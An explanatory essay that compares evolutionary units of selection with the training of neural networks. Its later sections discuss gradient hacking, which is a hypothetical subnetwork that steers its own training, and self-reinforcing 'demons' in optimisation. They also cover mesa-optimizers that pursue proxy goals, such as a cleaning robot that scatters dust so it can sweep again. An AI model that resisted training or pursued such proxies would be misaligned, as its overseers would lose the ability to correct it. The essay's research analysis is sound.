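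These clusters reproduce on their own. As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a branch snaps off and becomes a new cluster. All the cells in the branch descend from the one at its base, so each new cluster has passed through something close to a single-cell bottleneck. This bottleneck results from the way the cells are attached, so it did not have to be selected for.

The experiment has continued with strains from which the researchers had deleted a gene that daughter cells need to separate. Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues reported in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023) that over 600 daily rounds of selection, clusters in populations that did not use oxygen became about 20,000 times larger, big enough to see without a microscope, and about 10,000 times tougher. Their cells had become longer, which at first reduced crowding. Later the branches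 grew around one another, so a cluster held together even after many of the bonds between its cells had broken. Clusters in populations that competed for scarce oxygen became only about six times larger.

Tong, Bozdag and Ratcliff followed the experiment to 1,000 days in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025). Within the first 50 days, yeast with four copies of each chromosome had replaced the original yeast, which had two. Such duplications are usually unstable in the laboratory, but this one persisted for the remaining 950 days. The duplication makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger, and this helps explain why selection kept it.

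This is better evidence than the bacterial mats provide that group reproduction can arise as a by-product of how cells stick together. However, the researchers supplied the advantage of being large every day. The clusters also remain simple, with nothing like the separate reproductive cells of *Volvox*. They have become units of selection without much division of labour, so a group does not need much of it to become one.

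### Whether every transition began with a conflict

Cheats were central to the bacterial experiment, but the yeast clusters became larger and tougher with no cheats to overcome. In the history of life, too, cheats may have been central to the evolution of some groups and not others.

Bourke argues that conflict played no part in the origin of multicellularity because the first groups were small clones with too few cell divisions for mutations to matter. He adds that this was possible only because earlier organisms had already dealt with other conflicts by restraining transposable elements and driving genes and by inheriting mitochondria from one parent. Conflict became important again as bodies grew and cancer became a danger.

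In his view, social insects are different because a family is not a clone, and future workers could benefit from keeping their ability to mate, since they might replace the queen. Boomsma sees almost no role for conflict in either origin. He dates the transition to when workers become irreversibly committed to their role, and regards later developments such as policing as elaborations.

Part of this disagreement is about when the transition ends. If it ends when workers can no longer mate, then policing that evolved afterwards cannot have contributed to it. But Bourke also has a more substantial objection. For permanent workers to evolve, selection must favor helping over breeding for many generations in a row, and environmental conditions are unlikely to stay suitable for that long. He suggests that the colonies themselves may have kept helping advantageous, because less conflict allows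 larger and more productive colonies, and larger colonies in turn have less conflict.

Boomsma also argues that conflict inside an organism or a permanent colony affects only how it divides its resources, for example between sons and daughters, not how well it gathers them. Bourke offers fairly convincing counterexamples. A larva that develops into a surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker, and a tumour can cripple a body that has no other internal conflict. He also notes that lineages destroyed by conflict would not be around to study, so the harmony of living species may be misleading.

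Okasha warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that every transition had to solve a social dilemma, in which each member gains by letting the others do the work. He cites a complaint by Rainey and colleagues that some biologists who study microbes call any substance a cell releases a "public good", without checking whether making it lowers the cell's fitness or benefits its neighbours. Having applied the label, they are bound to find cheats. Clarke argues similarly that the steps by which a group forms may happen to leave no way to cheat, or that grouping may be so beneficial that groups persist despite a good deal of cheating.

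Cooperation doesn't have to lead to a transition. One biologist has suggested that humans may be stalled partway from individuals to groups. Okasha replies that moderate cooperation may itself be stable, and that a transition may require rare circumstances or luck. Cooperation among a group's members is therefore weak evidence that the group is becoming an individual.

### A new individual as a learned pattern of relations

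Watson and colleagues study how new units of selection originate by looking at the relations among their parts. They first ask when grouping affects which traits evolve. Suppose a trait benefits a cell, and benefits it more if its neighbour also has the trait. The cell is better off with the trait whatever its neighbour does, so grouping changes only how fast the trait spreads.

Suppose a pair does best if one cell reproduces and the other feeds it. Each cell should then take the role its neighbour has not taken, so neither role is better in itself and selection on single cells has no consistent direction. Logicians call this relation an "exclusive or", because exactly one of the two cells must reproduce. Watson and colleagues propose that a new individual needs relations of this kind, since otherwise one could predict which traits win by looking at the parts alone.

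Groups made up of different types have trouble reproducing. If a group starts each of its offspring from one cell, each will contain only one type, but if it starts them from several, the types can compete. The parts have to do different things while having the same fitness. Watson and colleagues see two solutions. Identical cells can adjust to their neighbours and develop differently, as in an animal's body, or different parts can reproduce at the same time, as chromosomes do. These match Queller's fraternal and egalitarian transitions, respectively.

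A rule such as "become whatever your neighbour is not" has a steady advantage even though neither type has one. This rule evolved in one model of paired, genetically identical cells. But the model's starting assumption that the cells are clones includes much of what a theory of transitions has to explain.

For larger networks, Watson and colleagues draw on a principle from neuroscience, often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together". Each connection changes to suit the current states of the two neurons it joins. The network can store patterns and improve at solving problems this way, even though no overall measure of success guides the changes. Watson and colleagues argue that natural selection does something equivalent when it acts on how strongly organisms affect one another.

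Power (2019) simulated an ecosystem in which each species stood for a number in a particular square of a Sudoku puzzle. Species competed strongly if together they broke the rules, such as two sixes in one row. Left alone, the ecosystem settled into poor solutions. Power then disturbed it repeatedly, while selection on individuals slowly altered the interactions between species. Each time the ecosystem settled, selection reinforced the interactions that suited that state, so interactions common to many such states grew strongest. In many cases the ecosystem came to solve puzzles that people find very hard, even though there was no selection among ecosystems.

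Watson and colleagues acknowledge that none of these models has produced a transition. The ecosystem does not reproduce, and its species still reproduce separately. They suspect that the models lack depth. A neural network needs an intermediate layer between input and output to compute an "exclusive or", and evolving relations may need layers too. So far the approach explains how selfish parts might become organized, but not how the resulting whole comes to have offspring, which is what ecological scaffolding explains best.

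### When a group can count as a maximizing agent

Once groups reproduce, one can ask whether they have become agents in Okasha's as-if sense. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) made this a mathematical question. They imagine that each group chooses its traits to maximize its expected number of offspring, and call a group optimal if no available set of traits would do better. They then check whether this picture correctly predicts changes in gene frequency by testing six links between the two.

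| Link | Clonal groups | Unlike members with equal expected fitness | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all groups are optimal, no gene should change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short, no gene should change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If all groups fall equally short, some new variant could spread | Holds | Fails | Fails |
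| If groups differ, a gene's change equals its covariance with group fitness | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| If no gene is changing and no variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Price's equation shows why the links depend on selection within groups. Its second term is the covariance between trait and fitness inside each group. That term is zero in a clone because the members carry the same genes, and under complete policing because all group members have the same expected fitness. In both cases, only selection between groups remains.

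When the second term is not zero, thinking of the group as an agent can get even the direction of change wrong. In the earlier example, where altruism had a cost of 0.3, anyone who looked only at the groups would have expected it to spread, but it declined.

The fourth link fails under policing because a better group may need several different mutants at once, and nothing ensures they will end up in the same group. A clone avoids this problem because a single mutant founder passes the new gene to every member. The sixth link therefore fails too, and policed groups can get stuck with traits that are not the best available.

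Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing cannot be an adaptation of the group, because the group doesn't count as an agent until something has suppressed the competition inside it. Honeybee workers, for example, police one another by eating each other's eggs, a behavior that evolved because it benefited the workers' own genes. Sterile workers are also neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to be an agent. A clone can be an agent without any sterile members, and sterile workers can still be in conflict with their queen over how many sons and daughters the colony should rear.

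No real group is entirely free of internal selection, but Gardner and Grafen would still treat a group as an agent if internal selection had a negligible effect on most of its traits. We make the same simplification when we treat an animal as an agent and ignore its driving genes.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept the method but find it ambiguous. "No gene should change in frequency" can refer to the genes actually present or to any gene that might be present, and the reading chosen affects which groups pass.

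In a clone, some members may receive more help than others and so have more offspring. No gene changes in frequency within the clone, because all its members are genetically identical. But if the members that received more help carried a distinctive gene, it would spread. So if one counts possible genes, the first and third links fail for clones unless their members also have equal fitness. All five links that Okasha and Paternotte consider hold for policed groups, provided one allows several members to mutate at once.

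Counting only actual genes favours clones instead. Suppose policed groups of four come in three kinds, AAAA, BBBB and AABB, and the mixed groups have the most offspring. If the two pure kinds are equally common and equally fit, A and B both stay at 50%. The groups differ in fitness, but no gene changes in frequency. This contradicts the fifth link as Okasha and Paternotte state it.

They don't choose between the two readings. The reading with possible genes seems more useful for large bodies, because mutations during growth will eventually produce the differences that a clone lacks at the start. On that reading, they prove that equal fitness within every group is necessary and sufficient for the links to hold.

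Their other objection goes back to George Williams, who distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. Suppose each herd consists of clones, all fast in some herds and all slow in others, and each deer's fitness depends only on its own speed. The herds pass the test, yet nothing about them evolved for the good of the herd. Contextual analysis cannot detect this, because each deer's speed is always the same as its herd's average. Okasha and Paternotte suggest asking what would happen if one changed the genes of a few deer. A slow deer in a fast herd would still do badly, so the herd did not cause the deer's success. With this addition, the test is about causes and cannot rely on statistics alone.

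Gardner and Grafen's model also treats all members of a group as interchangeable, which does not suit the insect colonies that first inspired the word "superorganism". *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the model to colonies with sterile workers and one queen, who produces all the offspring. By definition, there is no selection within such a colony. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both determine the colony's traits.

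Relatedness matters if the workers' genes have any influence on the colony. If the workers were unrelated to the queen, a gene that made them build a better nest would help her reproduce, but her offspring would not inherit it, and selection could not act on it. Any relatedness above zero is enough for selection to act. This fits the evidence that multiple mating, which lowers relatedness within a colony, appeared late in social insects. High relatedness may have been necessary for such colonies to evolve, but they can keep adapting as colonies without it.

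Twyman and Gardner also avoid the failure of the fourth link by introducing whole new groups into the population instead of single mutants, as could happen through migration. They think the same change would give policed groups all six links.

All six links fail if workers lay some of the eggs or if the colony has several queens. Twyman and Gardner note that complete reproductive monopoly by one queen is rare, and that biologists have described it only in some stingless bees and some ants. A honeybee colony does not strictly qualify, but so few of its workers lay successfully that treating it as an agent should usually give the right answer. The model also leaves out the difference between males and females, and therefore the conflict over sons and daughters.

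## Whether gradient descent makes the parts of a network compete

A neural network's circuits are groups of connected parameters that together do a particular job. Training strengthens some circuits far more than others, which looks like selection among parts. Tumours and driving genes can spread even when they harm the animal, so the comparison with them depends on whether a circuit can grow in a way that makes the network worse at its task.

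### Natural selection as a noisy gradient step

People who apply lessons from evolution to AI often appeal to a mathematical link between natural selection and gradient descent. Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, proved that a simplified form of natural selection takes, on average, a step of gradient descent.

In Sourbut's model, a genome is a list of numbers, and a score *f* depends on them. A parent splits into an exact copy and a copy with a small random mutation *m*, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The higher scorer has the better chance. Suppose the mutant wins with probability ½ + *k*(*m* · ∇*f*), where ∇*f* is the slope of the score and *k* is the strength of selection. The average change in the genome is then

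E[*m* × (½ + *k*(*m* · ∇*f*))] = *k*σ²∇*f*

where σ² is the variance of the mutations along any one direction. Mutations in opposite directions are equally common, so the ½ contributes nothing on average, and the sideways parts of the mutations cancel as well. What remains is a step straight up the slope. Gradient descent takes the same step if the loss is −*f*.

The proof assumes that the score never changes, that the genome has a fixed number of continuous values, and that mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. It also assumes a population of one or two and no recombination. Sourbut sketches another version with a large population and many mutations at once, but it requires genes to mix so thoroughly that every mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears. Sourbut says that none of the original assumptions is wholly true of real organisms.

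The commenter nostalgebraist objected to calling this an equivalence. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, but the model does so only under some selection rules. If the higher scorer always wins, for example, the average step is equally long on gentle and steep slopes. The noise differs too. In practice, engineers estimate the slope from a small random batch of training examples at each step. Suppose two parameters have no effect on the loss on average, but each example pushes both up or both down. Training will then move them up and down together, whereas mutations that are equally likely in every direction would move them independently.

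Sourbut replied that practical training methods also change the step size, and that a more detailed model of mutation would produce correlated changes. Sourbut conceded, however, that the proof does not show that the noise matches. The objection is a good argument against using the word "equivalence", but it does not affect the result about the average direction.

Sourbut lists driving genes and transposable elements among the things the models leave out, and this omission matters more for conflict between parts. In the basic model, a whole genome either becomes the next parent or does not, so no gene can spread separately from the rest. The proof therefore links gradient descent to evolution without internal conflict, and it cannot show that training makes the parts of a network conflict.

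Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, connect a different kind of gradient descent to the replicator equation, a standard description of how selection changes the make-up of a population:

dρ(*h*)/d*t* = ρ(*h*) × [*L̄* − *L*(*h*)]

Here ρ(*h*) is the share of type *h* in the population, *L*(*h*) is its loss and *L̄* is the average loss, so types with a below-average loss become more common. When there are too many types to track individually, a few parameters can describe the population, such as the centre and spread of a bell curve. Raab and colleagues prove that natural gradient descent on those parameters follows the replicator equation as closely as the parameters can represent. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution of types, rather than by how far it moves the parameters.

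The competitors in this theorem are complete hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a full setting of a network's parameters, the theorem describes selection among networks. Ordinary training keeps a single network, and the theorem does not apply to the circuits inside it.

### Two pathways and one error

A small example shows how the parts of one network can compete. The network has two pathways. Each pathway's strength *s* is the product of two parameters, *a* × *b*, as when a signal passes through two layers. The output is the sum of the two strengths, each weighted by the pathway's usefulness *u*, which is 1 for one pathway and 0.5 for the other. Training fits the output to a target of 1, with a loss of ½*e*², where *e* is the remaining error.

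Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, *a* changes at the rate *ueb* and *b* at the rate *uea*. If *a* and *b* start equal, they stay equal, and the strength of the pathway grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = 2*ues*

A pathway therefore grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strength, its usefulness and the remaining error. The less useful pathway always grows at half the percentage rate of the other, so when the more useful one has grown by a factor of 95, the less useful one has grown only by a factor of √95, or about 9.8. If both start at 0.01, they reach about 0.95 and 0.10. The output is then 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, the error is zero, and both stop growing. Without the other pathway, the less useful one would have reached 2.

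This is real competition, and it even follows the replicator equation, with 2*ue* as each pathway's fitness. How one-sided it becomes depends on the number of layers:

| Parameters multiplied in each pathway | Final strength, more useful | Final strength, less useful | Output from the less useful pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 2% |

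Initial values also affect the outcome. If each pathway has two parameters and the less useful pathway starts at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the final strengths are 0.61 for the more useful pathway and 0.78 for the less useful one, which then supplies 39% of the output. Training doesn't correct this, because the loss is zero either way.

What the pathways cannot do is gain by making the loss worse. Under gradient flow, each parameter *w* moves at the rate −∂*L*/∂*w*, so the loss changes at the rate

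d*L*/d*t* = −Σ (∂*L*/∂*w*)²

Every term in the sum is a square, so no parameter's movement raises the loss. The *t* haplotype in mice, by contrast, becomes more common by disabling sperm that the male could have used. The pathways compete only over which one reduces the same error, and each stops growing when that error is gone. This resembles complete shared fate, although it holds exactly only for infinitely small steps and for the loss on the full training data.

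In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) describe learning in such networks as a race between pathways. They found that parameters learn faster when they belong to more pathways. A part therefore learns faster by being useful in more places, unlike a driving gene, which spreads despite its effect on other genes. In one simulation, a network handled seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, with all the pathways running through the same middle layer. The weights in that layer grew about 2.6 times as large as those in the layers that served only one kind of input or output. The network also gave correct answers for combinations of input and output on which it had never trained. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the race to ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type.

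Early differences between pathways can affect the outcome of their competition. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports simulations in which one of two pathways could not learn for the first 15 of 1,000 rounds. This changed what that pathway ended up learning, and the effect was larger in deeper networks. According to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), the starting weights can determine whether one pathway finishes learning before the other begins.

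Larger steps can reverse the result. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied pathways that differ only in their starting strength. With small steps, the strongest comes to dominate. But a solution that uses one pathway lies in a narrow valley of the loss surface, where a large step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started. The resulting oscillations move strength from the dominant pathway to the others until the valley is wide enough for the step size. Sharing the work equally among *H* pathways of *L* layers multiplies the valley's curvature by *H*^(2/*L* − 1), a 46% reduction for two pathways of 20 layers. The theorem requires more than two layers, so it doesn't cover the *a* × *b* example, but Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small nonlinear network.

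### Competing circuits in language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain circuits that compete. Their attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. A transformer can predict a token from an association stored in its weights, such as "Turing" after "Alan". It can also use a circuit called an induction head to find an earlier "Alan" in the same document and copy whatever followed it, which works better in a text about the mathematician Alan Baker.

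Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found that in small transformers the memorising circuit forms first, because it needs only one kind of change to the weights. Once it gets the ordinary cases right, those cases no longer produce an error, and the induction head stops learning from them. Musat and colleagues proved that the share of the training signal left for the induction head is approximately

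*f*ᵣ + (1 − *f*ᵣ)*f*ᵥ

where *f*ᵣ is the share of tokens too rare to memorise and *f*ᵥ is how often a common token has an unusual successor. If both are 10%, the induction head receives 19% of the signal it would get without the memorising circuit. The two pathways in the earlier example interact in the same way, but here the competition has a consequence outside the training data. The circuit that wins early has learned nothing about unfamiliar tokens, and it delays the one that can handle them.

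A three-layer transformer can form an induction head through any of three circuits. Musat and colleagues varied the starting weights and found sharp boundaries between regions where different circuits won. Two of the circuits share a component and seem to help each other, while both compete with the third. One circuit tended to win only when a component of a rival also started out strong, possibly because that rival held back the other.

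Circuits can overlap so much that it is hard to say where one ends. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters after seeing two labelled examples. The networks first learned to copy the label of the matching example. Later they switched to recalling the label from training, but only if that label appeared among the examples. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

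To see what had changed, Singh and colleagues combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier stages. When the first layer came from after the initial phase, the hybrid network behaved almost exactly like the original. The second layer had therefore stayed much the same, while the first had changed its role. The copying strategy also could not emerge quickly without the slow development of the strategy that would replace it. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". It differs from a contest between two lineages in which one dies out, because the strategy that replaced copying reused most of its machinery.

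Ecological equations can nevertheless describe some of these contests. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first a network contains many circular representations of the numbers, each with its own frequency, but only a few survive. Those with strong initial signals and gradients are more likely to survive, and more survive when the network has more room to represent the numbers. Ding and colleagues found that linear equations inspired by models of competing species describe this process well. The fit supports the idea that representations compete for limited capacity, but the equations track only how strong each representation is, and a representation can become stronger without reproducing.

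Parts can also be harmful for a while. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a language model on a task where copying a repeated name gives the wrong answer. Early in training, heads that copy names make the model do worse. Other heads, which reduce support for the repeated name, become strongly helpful later. This resembles policing, but training strengthens the suppressing heads because they lower the common loss, so they need no separate benefit of their own. Training presumably produced the harmful heads because copying is useful in most other text.

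### Why a circuit has trouble breaking away

A part can become a lasting lineage at the whole's expense only if it has heritable differences from its rivals, selection has time to act on them, and the part can persist whether or not the whole succeeds. Training often runs for many thousands of steps, which is plenty of time, but it does not clearly meet either of the other two conditions.

Gradient descent does not copy circuits. A circuit's strength persists from one training step to the next, but a strong circuit leaves no more descendants than a weak one. A circuit therefore cannot build up adaptations through a line of slightly different copies, the way transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils have.

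Training also has no recombination. A network therefore lacks both the meiosis that a driver could bias and anything like the parliament of genes that could suppress the driver. In this respect it resembles an asexual organism, in which selfish elements rarely thrive.

Selection and gradient descent differ most in how they assign credit. Selection acts on a gene through the success of whole animals, each carrying thousands of other genes, so a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope of the loss for every parameter. The breeders of hens and microbial communities had to choose among whole groups and hope that the best ones had succeeded for heritable reasons. An engineer who trains a network doesn't have this problem, although each slope describes only the effect of a small change to one parameter while the others stay fixed.

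Gradient descent does not correct a circuit that has no effect on the loss, much as selection does not remove a transposable element that sits where it does no harm. But the element can still copy itself, whereas gradient descent does not make the circuit grow.

### How parts might still entrench themselves

Gradient descent can still fail to find a good solution. It follows only the local slope of the loss downward, so a pattern that steers it into a poor local minimum could persist without ever raising the loss. The demons johnswentworth describes are self-preserving patterns that exploit an imperfect search in this way.

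*Tessellating Hills* tests the idea on the loss function

*L* = −*x*₀ + ε Σ *x*ⱼ × splotchⱼ(*x*)

The first term rewards steady movement in the direction *x*₀. Each "splotch" is a repeating pattern of hills made from a few random waves, and ε is small. Pattern 7, for example, becomes stronger as *x*₇ increases. If its ridges happen to deflect the search towards higher *x*₇, the pattern becomes stronger and deflects the search even more.

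In a run with 16 patterns, *x*₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other coordinates wandered. Then a self-reinforcing combination of patterns grew rapidly. By about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a valley and *x*₀ had almost stopped rising.

The demonstration shows that demons are possible, but its designer agreed that the function is contrived and gives little evidence of how common they are. The formula builds in the feedback between a pattern's strength and the position of the search, and nobody has shown that real loss surfaces have this feedback. A commenter who reproduced the effect with a single pattern suspected that the search had caught on the first suitable ridge, with no selection among ridges. Another ran it with 1,000 patterns for 10,000 steps and thought it was heading for a similar trap. The search also took steps of a fixed length, so progress along *x*₀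 slowed as more of each step went sideways. A commenter on johnswentworth's post pointed out that an algorithm can restart or return to a saved copy, so even a real demon can delay it but cannot trap it forever.

Ryan Kidd, an AI safety researcher, asks a different question in *Selection processes for subagents*: why might training produce a network with several agent-like modules? He suggests five reasons, which he calls rough thoughts:

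- **Speed.** An animal that may have to fight or flee can prepare both plans in parallel and choose once it sees the predator.
- **Simplicity.** Training may find several small circuits with simple goals more easily than one large circuit with a complicated goal.
- **Predicting others.** A network that predicts groups of people may build models of their goals, and its own behaviour may come to depend on those models.
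- **Changing demands.** If an animal always needs food but meets predators only occasionally, separate systems for eating and hiding may be easier to acquire than a combined one.
- **Internal criticism.** A module that looks for flaws in another module's plans could improve the result.

Kidd also proposes tests, including one for the argument from speed. An experimenter could reveal a decisive fact only to the last layer of a network and check whether the earlier layers had developed separate modules for each possibility.

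In all five cases, though, training favours the modules because they help the network do its task. They divide the work, more like an animal's organs than its tumours. Modules could still conflict if each pursued a goal that usually, but not always, coincides with a low loss, and Kidd suggests that something like this may have happened in the human brain. But the conflict would then come from the goals the modules had learned, not from any advantage they gained by harming the network.

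"Coalitional Darwinism", a 2026 argument in *Fruit of Preterition*, comes closest to a theory of harmful parts. It starts from the fact that chance limits the precision of selection. Selection reliably acts on a fitness difference *s* only if *s* × *N* is at least 1, where *N* is the effective population size. In an effective population of 1,000, selection cannot reliably act on differences below 0.1%.

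Now suppose a part gains *s* by an act that costs the whole *r* × *s*. The part's behaviour can evolve and persist if selection among parts is precise enough to detect the gain and selection among wholes is too imprecise to detect the harm:

1/*N*(parts) ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(*r* × *N*(wholes))

With 100,000 parts, 1,000 wholes and *r* = 1, this allows gains between 0.001% and 0.1%. If the act harms the whole by more than 100 times what the part gains, no such range exists. On this account, a little internal conflict is normal even in a well-adapted organism and may be useful because it supplies variation for later selection.

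The same limit could also favor parts joining together. Many chemical networks in cells have a "bowtie" shape, with many pathways leading into and out of a small core. A weak pathway's effects may be too small for selection to act on when it works alone. Passing them through a core that influences everything else makes them easier to select on, though the pathway loses some fine control. Selection then improves the core and its connections, which makes the arrangement harder to undo. Saxe and colleagues' shared middle layer is partly similar, in that it also learned faster because many pathways ran through it.

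The author hopes to apply this analysis to circuits in language models, but leaves the derivation for neural networks to a later post and notes that the analysis doesn't bear directly on mesa-optimizers. Training also has a noise limit, because each batch of examples gives only a rough estimate of the slope, so a circuit that does very little harm could last a long time. This limit corresponds only to the right-hand side of the inequality. The left-hand side requires a process that rewards the part for its harmful act, and the argument includes no such process for gradient descent. Noise doesn't provide one, because it moves parameters at random and so gives the circuit no steady advantage.

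### Attempts to construct a part that resists training

Even if no such process favours harmful parts, a part might protect itself by influencing its own training, which is one form of gradient hacking. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture, in which an agent embedded in a larger network reshapes the loss surface so that lowering the loss also serves the agent's goal. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) likewise describes a hypothetical malign subnetwork that steers the gradients.

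The main obstacle is that training also adjusts the subnetwork's own parameters. If weakening the subnetwork slightly would lower the loss, gradient descent weakens it. A tumour faces no comparable check, since the body cannot calculate how much each cell contributes to the body's survival.

People who have tried to construct gradient hackers have had little success. The Conjecture essay reports a reasonable amount of time spent trying to build toy ones by hand, none of which worked, though its author says more imagination might have helped. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* examines one of the simplest proposals, which Evan Hubinger introduced as a hypothetical and no longer endorses.

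These failures are weaker evidence than the argument about slopes, because training can find solutions that nobody would think to build. The argument about slopes also has gaps. The Conjecture essay points out that a gradient hacker could survive an entire training run where the loss surface is extremely flat, and that gradient descent in practice has weaknesses that the ideal version lacks. Better optimizers would close the first gap because they are less sensitive to flatness. The essay concludes that improving the optimizer makes networks more capable and gradient hacking less likely.

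A harmful part therefore seems possible but hard to sustain, because it raises the loss. A whole network with a goal of its own, however, can pursue that goal and still have a very low loss.

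## Why being selected for a goal does not mean pursuing it

Suppose an animal has no conflict among its cells or genes. It grew from a single cell, none of its cell lineages has outcompeted the others, and each of its genes has the same chance of entering any sperm or egg. Its genes can leave more copies only if the animal has more offspring. Yet its brain may choose actions by how much food, status or sex they are likely to bring, and contain no representation of offspring.

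Shared fate and policing determine whose reproduction an animal's traits serve, but not what its brain treats as a goal. Gardner and Grafen's six links, for example, concern gene frequencies and numbers of offspring, so a group could satisfy all of them without anything inside it representing fitness.

Price's equation shows how this gap can persist. Let *z* be 1 for animals that want offspring and 0 for animals that want only sex. Where sex reliably leads to offspring, both kinds leave equally many, so Cov(*w*, *z*) is zero and selection favours neither. Contraception makes their numbers of offspring differ, but only after the brain has evolved. The covariance can also be zero because every animal has the same *z*. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, points out that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could value it and selection had no such people to favour. Closer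 agreement among the genes would not have closed the gap in either case.

### The argument for mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training a neural network could have a similar result. Their argument assumes that search is useful for the task, that many objectives fit the training data, and that training scores only performance.

Search isn't always useful. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but chess has too many positions to prepare for individually, so the best programs look ahead. Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Training supplies *P* bits, and the network will face *N* situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits. The remainder goes into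 ready-made responses, divided among the situations. Each situation then receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Search is worth adding until one more bit of it costs *N* bits of training, because a bit of search helps in every situation and a bit of tuning helps in only one. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*²:

| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
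|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are ten situations, but when there are 200, the best use of training is to build a searcher and prepare no responses. Real situations overlap, though, so tuning for one usually helps with others, which weakens the case for search.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach a search algorithm by small steps that each lower the loss, and a partly built search algorithm may not lower it. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem, and add that evolution favoured search for a reason that doesn't apply to training. A brain has to grow from a limited amount of DNA, and a general method for finding good actions takes less DNA to specify than a long list of responses. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

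The second premise applies beyond mazes with red doors. A robot that earns reward for cleaning might want to sweep as many dusty floors as possible, and would do well until it found that it could scatter the dust and sweep again. It might want dust in its vacuum cleaner, and eventually vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Or it might want to reduce the amount of matter in existence and clean only because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, in which case it would behave worse once it understood the world better.

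Training can also favor a proxy over the intended objective because the proxy takes less computation. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Similarly, a network that pursues a proxy may need less machinery than one that also has to model how the proxy relates to the reward, so gradient descent may find the simpler network first.

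Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training would have the wrong objective, since many wrong objectives fit the data for each right one. This doesn't follow from the count alone, because training is more likely to produce some of these objectives than others. For example, "reach the door" and "reach the door, except on Tuesdays" may fit the data equally well, but training is far more likely to produce the simpler one.

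The third premise is the strongest. Training scores what the network does, so the mesa-objective affects the score only through behaviour. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for light from a lamp, and pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that values light and an agent that values pressing the button will both press as often as they can, so the reward cannot favour one over the other.

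The argument shows that a mismatch is possible and gives some reasons to expect one. It doesn't depend on evolution. Hubinger and colleagues write of their comparison with human brains that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". Later writers have examined the comparison at length.

### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that training an AI resembles learning within a lifetime much more than it resembles evolution. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain with a way of learning and with rewards such as pleasure and pain. The brain then forms values through experience, so evolution doesn't set them. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. When the person dies, everything they learned is lost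 except what culture preserves. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, with no separate learning process in between.

Pope also denies that contraception is an example of a trained system failing in new conditions. People alive today formed their values in the modern world, so they and their ancestors are more like two training runs on different data than one system trained in Africa and then deployed in a city.

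This is a strong objection to treating low birth rates as a forecast for AI. But the comparison Pope prefers also has a gap, as Pope acknowledges, because people don't simply pursue the reward signals that their brains learn from. Most would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with reward if it also killed someone they loved. Still, people's values usually stay close to what they have found rewarding, so a person who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a world without them. On this comparison, we should expect learned goals to differ from the training criterion, but less than human values differ from genetic fitness.

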